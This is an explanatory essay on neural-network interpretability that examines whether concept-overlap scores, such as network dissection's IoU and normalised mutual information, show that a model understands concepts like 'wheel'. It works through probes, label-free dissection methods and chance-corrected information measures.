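# Concept-overlap scores as evidence of what a neural network understands

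## What is measured and what it would mean to understand

A concept score measures how closely the internal activity of a neural network lines up with a category that people have a word for, such as "dog", "brick" or "noun". Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, compute these scores because training produces a very large set of numbers but no explanation of what each one does. The two best-known scores are intersection over union (IoU), which compares the area where one part of a network is active with the area where people have marked a concept, and normalised mutual information (NMI), which applies information theory to the activity of a whole layer. Some researchers take a high score as a sign that the network has learned, or even understands, the concept. Others think the scores show much less.

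### A small classifier and its units

A small image classifier might be a network that sorts photographs into four classes: car, bicycle, boat and horse. Its input is a colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels, represented as 12,288 numbers. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new set of numbers from the one before. The basic part is the neuron, which Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes as a weighted sum followed by an activation function, for instance one that turns every negative sum into zero. The resulting numbers are called activations. The last layer produces four of them, one per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest activation. During training, an algorithm compares these answers with the correct ones and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. The training data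 consist only of photographs and the four class names, so the network is never given the word "wheel".

Suppose the third layer has 20 channels. Each channel applies the same weights at every position in the photograph, producing an 8-by-8 grid of activations that coarsely maps where a certain pattern occurs. Together, the 1,280 activations are the layer's representation of the photograph. A unit is one part of that representation, such as a single channel. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use "unit" for anything that assigns a single number to an input. That includes a neuron, a weighted mix of neurons (a "direction" in the space of activations), and a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many.

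Wheels are a realistic example. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes work by Olah and colleagues in which a network trained only to classify photographs formed internal representations of windows, wheels and car bodies as steps towards recognising cars. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the method of that name, shows on its first page a unit from an object classifier that responds to bicycle wheels.

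### Labels and probes

Checking whether a unit matches "wheel" requires a labelled concept set, which is a collection of photographs in which someone has marked the wheels. Bau and colleagues built theirs, called Broden, by merging several older image collections so that every label corresponds to an English word. It covers scenes, objects, materials, textures, colours and 234 parts of objects. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

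For the purposes of a score, a named concept is a word plus a set of marks. If the annotators marked only the wheels of cars, then "wheel" means "car wheel". A unit that matches a concept missing from the annotations will score badly, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge, even if the match would be obvious to a person.

Researchers score a unit by comparing a list of concept labels with a list of the unit's activations. For six photographs, of a car, a bicycle, a cart, a boat, a horse and a house, the labels for "wheel" are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The strongest activation of one channel in each photograph might be 5.1, 4.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.0, 0.1, so the channel responds to the car and the bicycle but misses the cart. Oikarinen and colleagues found that 19 existing, seemingly different methods for judging descriptions of units all fit this form. The methods differ in the formula that compares the lists,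 where the labels come from, whether an entry stands for a whole image, a pixel or a word, and which inputs the researchers chose.

A linear probe compares the labels with the whole representation at once. Alain and Bengio introduced it in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The probe is a separate, very simple classifier that computes

p(wheel) = σ(w · h + b)

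where h is the list of 1,280 activations, w holds one weight for each of them, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A researcher fits w and b on some of the labelled photographs and measures accuracy on the rest, while the classifier's own weights stay fixed. Alain and Bengio observed that the classes became steadily easier to separate in this way from one layer to the next.

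High probe accuracy shows that a researcher can recover the label from the activations, but not what the probe is detecting. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that a probe can succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the property of interest. If nearly every photograph with a wheel also shows a road, a probe that detects asphalt will pass as a probe for wheels. Low accuracy does not prove that the activations lack the information, which may be in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

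### Four claims about "wheel"

Suppose a probe on the third layer of a classifier identifies photographs with wheels 95% of the time. To say that the classifier "has the concept" of a wheel could mean at least four different things, and the probe's accuracy is much stronger evidence for some of them than for others.

The weakest claim is that the representation contains information about wheels, meaning that someone who knew the 1,280 activations could guess better than chance whether the photograph contains a wheel. This claim is easy to satisfy, because even the raw pixels carry that information, or people could not see the wheel. *Conditional probing* (2021) shows formally that, with no limit on how complicated the decoding may be, two representations are equally useful if each can be converted into the other without loss. For example, shuffling the pixels by a fixed, reversible rule would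 preserve the information about the wheel, although nobody would recognise it.

A stronger claim is that the information is present in an easily read form. What counts as easy depends on the method used to read it. A linear probe may combine evidence from all 20 channels, whereas a match between "wheel" and one channel is more demanding because that channel must detect wheels by itself. If the evidence is spread thinly across channels, the probe succeeds but no single channel matches. Both kinds of result are informative. Wheels can appear anywhere in a picture and at any size, so a weighted sum of raw pixels would detect them poorly. If a weighted sum works at the third layer, the earlier layers have made wheels easier to detect. *Conditional probing* describes this as constructing usable information. Computation cannot add to the information in the pixels, but it can make that information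 easier to extract.

Whether the model uses the information depends on what happens after the third layer. If almost every car in the training photographs stands on a road, the last layer could separate cars from boats by the asphalt and give the wheel evidence a weight close to zero. The probe would still score 95%. To find out whether the model uses the wheel information, a researcher has to intervene by removing or altering it and checking whether the score for "car" changes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the general point that evidence from observing a model does not by itself justify claims about what would happen if one changed it.

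Experiments show that information can be readable from a network's activations even when the network makes little use of it. *The Objective Decides* (2026) describes a network trained to predict the next state of a physical system. A linear probe recovered the system's energy from the network's activations almost perfectly, yet changing that energy signal altered the next prediction no more than a change in a random direction did. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports both used and unused information in two-layer models. Nesting depth was readable, but removing it had almost no effect, whereas blocking the one connection that carried the identity of the most recent open bracket severely impaired performance. Larger models can behave similarly. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), the broader category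 that a term belongs to was linearly readable in all four language models tested, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions that encoded it often had only weak control over the predicted words. The same problem arises in studying brains. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite work on human vision in which an object's category was decodable from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it.

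Interventions also have limits. If removing the wheel information changes nothing, the network may hold a second copy elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues point out. A change shows that the removed part mattered, but Hu and colleagues caution that it doesn't show what the part was doing. A channel whose removal hurts car recognition might respond to wheels, or to any dark disc.

That last possibility also separates use from the fourth claim, that the model understands the concept. A classifier could raise its score for "car" whenever a dark disc appears low in the frame. It would be using useful information about wheels, but it would also treat a manhole cover as a wheel and miss a wheel hanging on a garage wall.

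### What understanding a concept involves

Philosophers do not agree on what concepts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) lists three main candidates: mental representations, abilities, and abstract objects such as the meanings of words. On the abilities view, having the concept CAT might be the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Those who take concepts to be mental representations, the standard position in cognitive science, still expect them to support such abilities. According to the entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people use them to categorise things and to reason about them. So these abilities can serve as a test of whether something has a concept, without settling what concepts are.

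For "wheel", the test has roughly three parts. The model should sort cases correctly, accepting a spoked bicycle wheel and a solid cart wheel and rejecting a dinner plate. It should also draw the right consequences, as a person does when inferring that a thing on wheels will roll, although a four-class classifier can show little more than that a wheel makes "car" or "bicycle" more likely and "horse" less likely. Finally, it should apply the concept in new settings, such as to a pencil sketch or a vehicle absent from the training photographs. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) defines extending a concept to new instances and inferring new conclusions from it as separate capacities. Each capacity also comes in degrees. Freiesleben gives the example of a child who can add positive numbers but fails when one is negative, and has therefore learned addition to some extent.

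People who have one of these abilities tend to have the others, which is why a short exam works. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways, so a correct definition from a person is good evidence for the other abilities. A model may fail in ways no person would. The seven language models they tested gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time, but then failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of a concept they had just defined. Newer models have replaced all seven, so the figures are out of date, but the argument does not depend on them. Success on one kind of task carries over to another only if the model's errors have the same structure as ours. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, reaches a related conclusion using the example of a system that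 answers every possible question about its map but cannot make a map of anywhere else. A claim that a model understands "wheel" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which abilities it covers.

### When a score counts as evidence

Concept scores do not measure these abilities directly, so they can only serve as evidence of understanding. A high score is evidence that a model understands a concept to the degree that the score is more likely if the model understands the concept than if it does not. This is an instance of the law of likelihood, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*. The strength of the evidence is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. In a murder mystery from Arbital's *Likelihood ratio*, Professor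 Plum would have chosen a knife with probability 25% and Mrs White with probability 5%, so a knife wound favours Plum by a factor of 5.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a high score for "wheel" occurs in 90% of models that understand the concept and in 80% of those that do not. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125. Someone who started at even odds that a model understands "wheel" would move to 1.125 to 1, or a probability of about 53%. The high score provides almost no evidence of understanding because most models that do not understand the concept get one too. If only 10% of those models scored high, the ratio would be 9 and the same person would end at 90%.

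The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio between the two rates. If a high score is so hard to reach that only 9% of models that understand get one, and 1% of those that do not, it also multiplies the odds of understanding by 9. Low scores are evidence too, and sometimes stronger evidence than high ones. When 90% of models that understand and 80% of those that do not score high, a low score occurs in 10% of the first group and 20% of the second, so it lowers an even chance of understanding to one in three. Such a test would be better at raising doubts about understanding than at confirming it.

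Nobody has the real percentages, because obtaining them would take a collection of models whose understanding had been established by other means. The law of likelihood also has opponents, including the classical school of statistics that goes back to Fisher, Neyman and Pearson, and some of its strictest supporters would apply it only to hypotheses that imply exact probabilities. "The model does not understand" is not that precise, because it covers networks with random weights, networks that rely on asphalt and networks that rely on dark discs. A high score may be rare in one of these groups and common in another, so a result that rules out random weights can fail to rule out reliance on asphalt. The useful question about any high score is therefore which kinds of model without understanding would also have produced it.

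There are three main views on whether overlap with named concepts shows understanding. The first is that overlap is itself evidence of understanding. The second is that the model must also use the matching part and connect it with others. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) relates this requirement to philosophical criteria for representation. The third is that human concepts are the wrong standard, because a network may work with categories for which people have no word. The views differ on whether high scores would arise anyway through chance or the choice of labels, whether scores rise and fall with accuracy, whether the model uses the parts that match, and whether a good score predicts competence with the concept.

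## Network dissection: matching single units to labelled concepts

In network dissection, Bau and colleagues compute an IoU for every unit with every concept, then count the concepts that each layer's units match. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) later described the method at greater length and tested how much its settings matter.

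### From photograph to score

The human-labelled regions come from the Broden collection, which has more than 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts, according to *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018). The concepts fall into six categories: 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. (These add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words count as both an object and a part.) A typical colour appears in about 59,000 images, but a typical scene appears in only 38. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, so a unit could match "kitchen" perfectly only if it were active everywhere in every kitchen image.

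The next step is to decide where a unit counts as active. Over 1,000 photographs, a channel's 8-by-8 grid in the small classifier (its activation map) yields 64,000 activations. The researcher picks the cut-off T that only the top 0.5% of them exceed, which here means 320 activations:

P(a > T) = 0.005

Each unit has its own cut-off, which is the same for every photograph. A picture of a bicycle may therefore contain ten active cells and a picture of a lake none.

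The grid is much coarser than the marked regions, so the researcher enlarges it to the size of the photograph. Bilinear interpolation fills the gaps with a smooth blend of the neighbouring values. Every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T belongs to the unit's mask, M. The pixels that people labelled with the concept form the concept's mask, L. The score of unit k for concept c is then

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

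where the bars count pixels and the sums run over images x. Because the division comes after the summing, photographs in which the concept is large count for more. The sums include only images with at least one label from the same category as c, since many images in Broden have no labels at all for, say, materials.

Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels, the concept covers 2,500, and they share 400. Together they cover 1,000 + 2,500 − 400 = 3,100 pixels, so the IoU is 400/3,100, or about 0.13. 40% of the unit's active area lies on the concept, and that overlap covers 16% of the concept's area. The IoU is lower than either figure because its denominator includes both the active pixels outside the concept and the concept pixels the unit misses.

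Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeds 0.04. If a unit passes this threshold for several concepts, they keep only the one with the highest IoU. They then count the different concepts that a layer's units detect, and call this the number of unique detectors. A layer in which ten units match "dog" and five match "wheel" has fifteen detectors but only two unique detectors.

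### How the cut-off limits the score

Keeping only the top 0.5% of activations limits how high an IoU can go. This makes scores such as 0.13, which looks poor, and 0.04, which looks like almost nothing, hard to interpret. The limit is easiest to see if every pixel has a label, so that the sums cover the whole collection.

Take a concept that covers 10% of all pixels. If every active pixel of a unit falls inside it, the intersection is 0.5% of the pixels and the union is 10%. The IoU is then 0.05, and no unit can do better. A unit unrelated to the concept would still have a tenth of its active area there by chance, for an IoU of about 0.005. The threshold of 0.04 lies close to the top of that range. For small concepts it lies close to the bottom:

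| Share of pixels the concept covers | IoU of an unrelated unit | Highest possible IoU | Share of active area that must lie on the concept to reach 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0025 | 1.00 | 8% |
| 2% | 0.004 | 0.25 | 19% |
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.05 | 81% |
| 20% | 0.005 | 0.025 | impossible |

So a "detector" of a small object can have more than 90% of its active area outside that object, while a detector of something large must have nearly all of its active area inside it. The limits are less exact in the real method, because a unit may be active on more or less than 0.5% of the pixels in the images that carry a given category of label.

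Broden's eleven colours together cover every pixel, so each covers 9% on average, and a colour of that size can reach an IoU of at most about 0.055. Zhou and colleagues varied the cut-off and found that looser cut-offs matched more units to colours, textures and large regions, while tighter ones missed some objects. One unit matched paintings and another matched horses at the standard cut-off, but the best label for both was "brown" when the cut-off was loose enough.

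*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports the same drift from objects to colours in 100 randomly chosen units. It argues that region size cannot explain the drift, and that units respond to different concepts at different strengths of activation. Region size and these different responses may both contribute. If the active area grows from 0.5% to 4% of pixels, the highest possible IoU rises from 0.055 to 0.44 for an average colour and falls from 1 to 0.125 for an object covering 0.5% of pixels, which alone would favour colours. But a horse unit may well respond weakly to brown things in general, and in that case "horse" describes only its strongest activations.

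### The check against human raters

Bau and colleagues also tested whether people agreed with the labels. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), trained to recognise places. In earlier work, people had looked at the image patches that most activated each unit and written a short phrase to describe them. A unit counted as interpretable if other raters confirmed its phrase. Raters then saw fifteen images with the unit's active patches highlighted, plus a word or phrase, and voted on whether the description fit most of the patches. They did not know whether a person or network dissection had supplied the description.

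| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrase judged descriptive | Dissection label judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The method's labels are much better in the last layer than in the first, but human labels are better in every layer. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result at conv1 to Broden having too few colours and textures to describe what those units respond to. The breakdown by Zhou and colleagues fits that explanation. At conv5, raters accepted 75% of the method's labels for object units but only 39% for texture units, for which they accepted 96% of the human phrases. Some disagreements affect what a unit can be said to represent. For one conv4 unit, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the method chose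 "crosswalk". A unit that responds to any horizontal lines would overlap with crosswalks without being specific to them.

The raters saw only the patches that activated each unit most. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this doesn't test whether the label fits the unit's weaker activations, or whether other images of the concept activate the unit at all. A unit that responds only to red buses would pass as a "bus" unit if all fifteen images showed red buses. They propose measuring the correlation between a unit's activations and the presence of the concept across all inputs. Doing this in full would cost about $600 for one unit and one label, so they choose the most informative images and correct statistically for raters' mistakes, which they estimate at 13% of answers. These changes cut the estimated cost of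 their whole study from $108,000 to $720. The 71% at conv5 is therefore good evidence that the labels fit the units' strongest responses, but little evidence that they fit the rest.

### Freiesleben's objection to the numbers

Freiesleben finds the method impressive overall but weak in its details. He writes that Bau and colleagues give no reason for the threshold of 0.04, and that even the best units they show reach an IoU of only about 0.3. In ResNet, the deep network with the most unique detectors, only a small fraction of units pass the threshold for any concept. About a quarter of Broden's concepts match at least one unit, while as many as 37 units match "airplane".

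Bau and colleagues had said that the exact threshold makes little difference to their findings, because changing it alters how many units count as detectors but not the order of the networks. This is a good defence of using the score to compare networks, which is mainly how they use it. It doesn't support the claim that a particular unit detects a particular concept, because a ranking can be stable even when most of the individual matches are loose. The ranking also depends on what one counts. Zhou and colleagues rank ResNet first by number of unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, but VGG comes first when that number is divided by the number of units in the layer. They prefer the raw number because it reflects how many different concepts a network covers, but they also list a possible bias towards large networks among the method's weaknesses.

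How good a score of 0.3 is depends partly on how many of the pixels the concept covers. For a concept that covers a tenth of them, 0.3 would be impossible. Most of the best matches are probably with things that cover far less, such as buses and aeroplanes, for which Zhou and colleagues report IoUs above 0.25. Such scores are dozens of times what an unrelated unit would get. Some of the shortfall from a perfect score must also come from the grid, which is too coarse to follow the edge of a wing. Still, if two regions of equal size have an IoU of 0.3, each has 54% of its area outside the other. Freiesleben is right that this is a long way from a unit that is active on aeroplanes and nothing else. The comparison with an unrelated unit also makes the scores look slightly better than they are, because the method picks the best match from more than a thousand concepts, and the best of that many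 chance matches scores higher than a typical one.

The unmatched concepts are evidence against the idea that networks store each concept in its own unit. They are weaker evidence that the network lacks those concepts, which may be spread over several units. Fong and Vedaldi tested this possibility by training a weighted combination of a layer's channels to mark each concept and comparing it with the best single channel. On average, the combinations were better at both marking where a concept was and deciding whether an image contained it. For some colours, they did up to four times as well. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, performance at marking objects peaked with about 16 channels. Other concepts go unmatched because the labels are too broad. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit for the legs of wooden stools, which would score badly on "chair".

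Because 37 units are labelled "aeroplane", no single one of them is the network's representation of aeroplanes. Zhou and colleagues observed that units in the same network with the same label often respond to things that look different, so some of the 37 may respond to white fuselages and others to tails. A single unit can also respond to different things, as one in GoogLeNet did to jets and white ellipsoids, but the method keeps only the best-matching label. Later researchers extended the method to describe such units with logical combinations such as "cat or dog".

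Freiesleben's remaining objection is that overlap does not reveal whether the network relies on a unit, which takes ablation to find out.

### Labels without hand-drawn masks

Broden limits the method to concepts that people have already marked pixel by pixel. In 2020, Bau and colleagues avoided part of this manual work by taking the masks from a segmentation model, a network trained to divide an image into labelled regions. That model could label only the concepts in its own training data. Since 2022, researchers have mostly replaced the fixed list of concepts with free text.

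*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced a system called MILAN, which learns from human descriptions of units. Its training data cover 20,000 units from seven networks. For each unit, three people looked at the fifteen images that excited it most, with the active regions highlighted, and described what the regions had in common. MILAN then looks for the description d of a new unit's images E that maximises

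log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The first term is high if a person would probably describe those images that way. The second, with λ set to 0.2, penalises phrases that people use for any unit. On networks left out of its training, MILAN's descriptions scored between 0.31 and 0.38 for similarity in meaning to the human ones, while network dissection's labels scored between 0.21 and 0.25. MILAN can produce labels such as "splashes of water", for which Broden has no equivalent. It has also mislabelled brass instruments as noodle dishes, and it sometimes describes the background instead of the highlighted region.

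*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) needs no human descriptions of units. It uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions that can score how well any text fits any image. The method scores every test image against 20,000 common English words, which gives each word a list of scores, one per image. Averaging a unit's activation map over each image gives the unit a list of the same length. The unit's label is the word whose list best matches the unit's, under a formula that puts most weight on the images that strongly activate the unit and, like MILAN's, penalises words that are likely regardless of the unit.

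The last layer of a classifier allows a fair test of both methods, because each unit there represents a known class. Given the same images and concepts, CLIP-Dissect found the exact class name for 58% of these units and network dissection for 44%. Hidden units have no known correct labels to check against. CLIP-Dissect also averages each unit's activation map, which discards where in the image the unit was active. It could therefore give the same label to a unit for wheels and a unit for roads if wheels and roads always appear together. Its labels also tend to be abstract. When *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) repeated both methods on 100 random resamplings of the data, CLIP-Dissect gave a wider variety of labels, including "fostering" and "bibliographic". It is unclear what an image classifier would be detecting in either case.

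Replacing human annotators with a model also changes what the score measures. A match now shows agreement between two networks, so the label is only as reliable as the second network's ability to match the word to images. Specialised fields may need a second network trained on their own data. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025), for instance, uses a model trained on mammograms and their reports to label units in networks that analyse breast scans.

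La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, keep the IoU but replace the human-made masks with masks from a newer kind of segmentation model, which marks whatever concepts the user types in. They also divide each unit's activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and label each range separately, so their scores are not strictly comparable with those from 2017. In a network trained on scenes, the average IoU for the strongest activations was 0.079 with machine-made masks and 0.070 with human-made ones, but only 56% of the labels agreed. Some disagreements were trivial, such as "CD player" against "video player", but others involved very different concepts. Two labels can evidently fit a unit about equally well, so a respectable score does not show that the label is right.

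They also used human masks of ordinary scenes to test a network trained to tell bird species apart. One of its best matches was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328. That is higher than the best examples Freiesleben complained about, even though the concept is of no use in classifying birds. I suspect the unit responds to some colour or texture that pool tables share with the backgrounds of bird photographs. Whatever the cause, a high IoU can reflect which images a researcher happened to test.

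The newest methods generate their own test images. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a label for a unit and an image generator draws five pictures of it. The label's score is the unit's average activation on those pictures. The process runs for ten rounds, with the language model using the scores so far to propose better labels. One unit's label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". About a quarter of the labels *LINE* found were missing from the standard vocabularies.

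LINE did best on a benchmark that measures how reliably pictures of a label excite the unit more than other images do. It scored 0.95 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the benchmark, like LINE, uses generated pictures, so it measures almost exactly what LINE optimises. Zaigrajew and colleagues also measured the correlation between each unit's activations and how well the images fitted its label, as scored by another model. LINE came first overall on this measure, but an older method, Describe-and-Dissect, scored higher on both networks trained on scenes, and no method averaged above about 0.08 on any network. Correlations are bound to be low when a concept is rare, but a label can still leave most of a unit's activity unexplained even if pictures of it reliably excite the unit. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues used people to compare labelling methods by correlation. The best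 method describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts dog to two parts cat, and it scored higher than the methods based on language models.

Researchers now apply the same tools to sparse autoencoders. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses vision-language models to label both ordinary channels and autoencoder features, adding contrasting examples to the prompt. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) instead compare each feature with attributes that people have marked in images, arguing that such labels record what human observers notice. Their F1 score equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU) when computed on the same two sets, so the IoU of 0.13 in the earlier example would become 0.23. They apply it to whole images instead of pixels, and they let several features match one concept together.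 For "striped belly", one feature may respond to stripes and another to bellies, and neither would score well alone.

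## Normalised mutual information: matching a whole representation to concepts

Network dissection can miss a concept when many units share the evidence for it. Normalised mutual information (NMI) uses all of a layer's units at once. A researcher clusters images with similar activations, then measures how much information the clusters give about the human labels. NMI can compare any two groupings of the same objects, and much of the research on its faults comes from other fields, such as the study of social networks.

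### One hundred dogs and cats

Take 100 images, of which 50 show dogs and 50 show cats. The entropy of the labels measures how uncertain a person would be about the label of an image picked at random:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of images with label y. An even split between dogs and cats gives an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss. With 90 dogs and 10 cats, the entropy would be only 0.47 bits, because guessing "dog" would usually be right.

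Suppose a network's activations form two clusters of 50 images. One contains 40 dogs and 10 cats and the other 10 dogs and 40 cats, so each is 80% pure. Someone who knows an image's cluster is still somewhat uncertain about its label. The conditional entropy measures what remains:

H(Y | C) = −Σ p(c, y) log₂ p(y | c)

The sum runs over every pairing of a cluster c with a label y, and in this case it comes to 0.72 bits. The mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

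I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C) = 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits

Mutual information is the same in both directions. Knowing the labels reduces uncertainty about the clusters by H(C) − H(C | Y), which is also 0.28 bits.

Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either grouping. NMI divides it by an average of the two entropies, so that identical groupings score 1 and independent ones score 0:

NMI(C, Y) = I(C; Y) / ½[H(C) + H(Y)]

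This version divides by the arithmetic mean of the two entropies, the default for *normalized_mutual_info_score* in the Python library scikit-learn. Other versions divide by the geometric mean √(H(C) H(Y)), the larger entropy or the smaller one. Here the two clusters are equal in size, as are the two classes, so both entropies are 1 bit and every version gives 0.28.

The versions disagree when one grouping is finer than the other. Suppose the network instead forms four clusters of 25, two with only dogs and two with only cats. Knowing the cluster now determines the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the most it can be, but the clusters have an entropy of 2 bits. The NMI is 1/1.5 = 0.67 with the arithmetic mean, 0.5 with the maximum and 1 with the minimum. It is not obvious which score is appropriate, because the extra clusters might separate puppies from adult dogs or dogs on grass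 from dogs on carpet, and we can't tell which from the labels.

A network could also put every image in its own cluster. That takes no knowledge of animals, yet each cluster is pure, so the mutual information is again 1 bit. The entropy of the clusters is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, which gives an NMI of 1/3.82 = 0.26 with the arithmetic mean. This is almost the score of the two clusters that were 80% pure. Dividing by the minimum of the two entropies instead would give an NMI of 1.

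Less extreme groupings have the same problem. If someone sorts the images into 50 random pairs, about half the pairs will contain two animals of the same kind by chance. The mutual information then averages 0.49 bits, well above the 0.28 bits for the two clusters that had some connection with the animals.

### Subtracting what chance would give

Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, measured this effect by assigning data points to clusters at random, 10,000 times for each number of clusters, and comparing the results with a fixed "true" grouping. The average NMI rose steadily with the number of clusters, most visibly when there were few data points per cluster. A random grouping into seven clusters was therefore more likely to score high than one into three.

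Their remedy is adjusted mutual information (AMI). It starts from the mutual information that two groupings would share by luck. To define luck, they keep the size of every cluster and every class but shuffle which images belong to them, and then average over all possible shuffles. They derive an exact formula for this average, written E[I], so nobody has to do the shuffling. With the arithmetic mean, the adjusted score is

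AMI(C, Y) = (I(C; Y) − E[I]) / (½[H(C) + H(Y)] − E[I])

A perfect match still scores 1, but a random grouping now scores 0 on average. When every image has its own cluster, each shuffle gives exactly 1 bit of mutual information, so the AMI is (1 − 1)/(3.82 − 1) = 0.

| Grouping of the 100 images | Mutual information (bits) | NMI, arithmetic mean | NMI, maximum | NMI, minimum | AMI, arithmetic mean |
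|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, each 80% pure | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Four pure clusters of 25 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 50 random pairs, on average | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0 |
| One cluster per image | 1 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 1 | 0 |

The adjustment hardly changes the score of the four pure clusters, because random grouping would almost never produce them. Their score is still a third below perfect because they divide the data more finely than the labels do. AMI corrects for chance, but it doesn't measure whether a finer grouping is a mistake.

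### Published analyses of the bias

*Proof of biased behavior of Normalized Mutual Information* (Mahmoudi and Jemielniak, 2024) works through a similar case with 40 items in eight true groups of five. Putting each item in its own group gives an NMI of 0.72, while merging the true groups into two gives only 0.50. Merging them into four and splitting them into 27 both give 0.80. The adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of items that both groupings keep together and corrects for chance, falls to 0 when each item has its own group. Mahmoudi and Jemielniak conclude that NMI is unsuitable for judging groupings at all, but their example supports only the narrower claim that NMI misleads when the groupings differ in their number of groups.

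Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, explain the bias by treating mutual information as the amount by which knowing the clusters shortens a message. Suppose someone wants to send the 100 labels to a receiver who already has the clusters. It helps the receiver to know how many dogs and cats each cluster contains, but ordinary mutual information doesn't count the length of this table. The table is short for two clusters, but for 100 clusters of one image each it is a complete list of the labels, so the message is no shorter overall. Jerdee and colleagues subtract the length of the table and call the result the reduced mutual information, which is exactly zero when each cluster holds one object and the true groups are of equal size.

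They also object to dividing by an average of both entropies. The denominator then depends on the grouping under test, so the division can reverse a comparison. In one example, grouping A shares more information with the true grouping than grouping B, but B has the higher NMI because its entropy is lower. They recommend dividing by the entropy of the true grouping alone, which is the same for every candidate. This works only with the reduced measure, because dividing ordinary mutual information by the entropy of the labels would give a perfect score to one cluster per image in the dog-and-cat example.

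Jerdee and colleagues tested the measures on algorithms that find communities in networks, meaning groups of points with many links among themselves. They generated the networks themselves, so they knew the right answer. On many of the networks, standard NMI favoured a version of one algorithm that found far too many communities. It also gave that version a high score on networks with so little structure that every algorithm should have failed. AMI and the reduced measure led to fairly similar conclusions, although AMI was more lenient where the communities were hardest to detect. Jerdee and colleagues attribute this to AMI's model of chance, which gives most weight to tables with nearly even counts.

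Researchers comparing networks can remove most of the problem with no extra effort by using AMI, which scikit-learn's documentation suggests as an alternative. However, its baseline is a shuffled grouping, which is much easier to beat than an untrained network.

### Reverse probing

In *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) used mutual information to assess self-supervised image models, which learn from photographs without labels. A linear probe tests one concept at a time, so a thousand concepts give a thousand accuracies. There is no natural way to combine these, since some concepts are harder to predict than others. Combinations of concepts, such as "red apple", are also mostly too rare to train a probe on. A reverse probe instead uses all of an image's labels at once to predict something about its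 representation.

Laina and colleagues group the activations into clusters and predict the clusters, because the size of the error in predicting the activations themselves would depend on their scale, which has nothing to do with concepts. They use K-means, which places K centres among the data points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps. For a ResNet-50 network, each point is the list of 2,048 activations that one photograph produces in the final pooling layer. The photographs come from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 labelled classes, and K is also 1,000.

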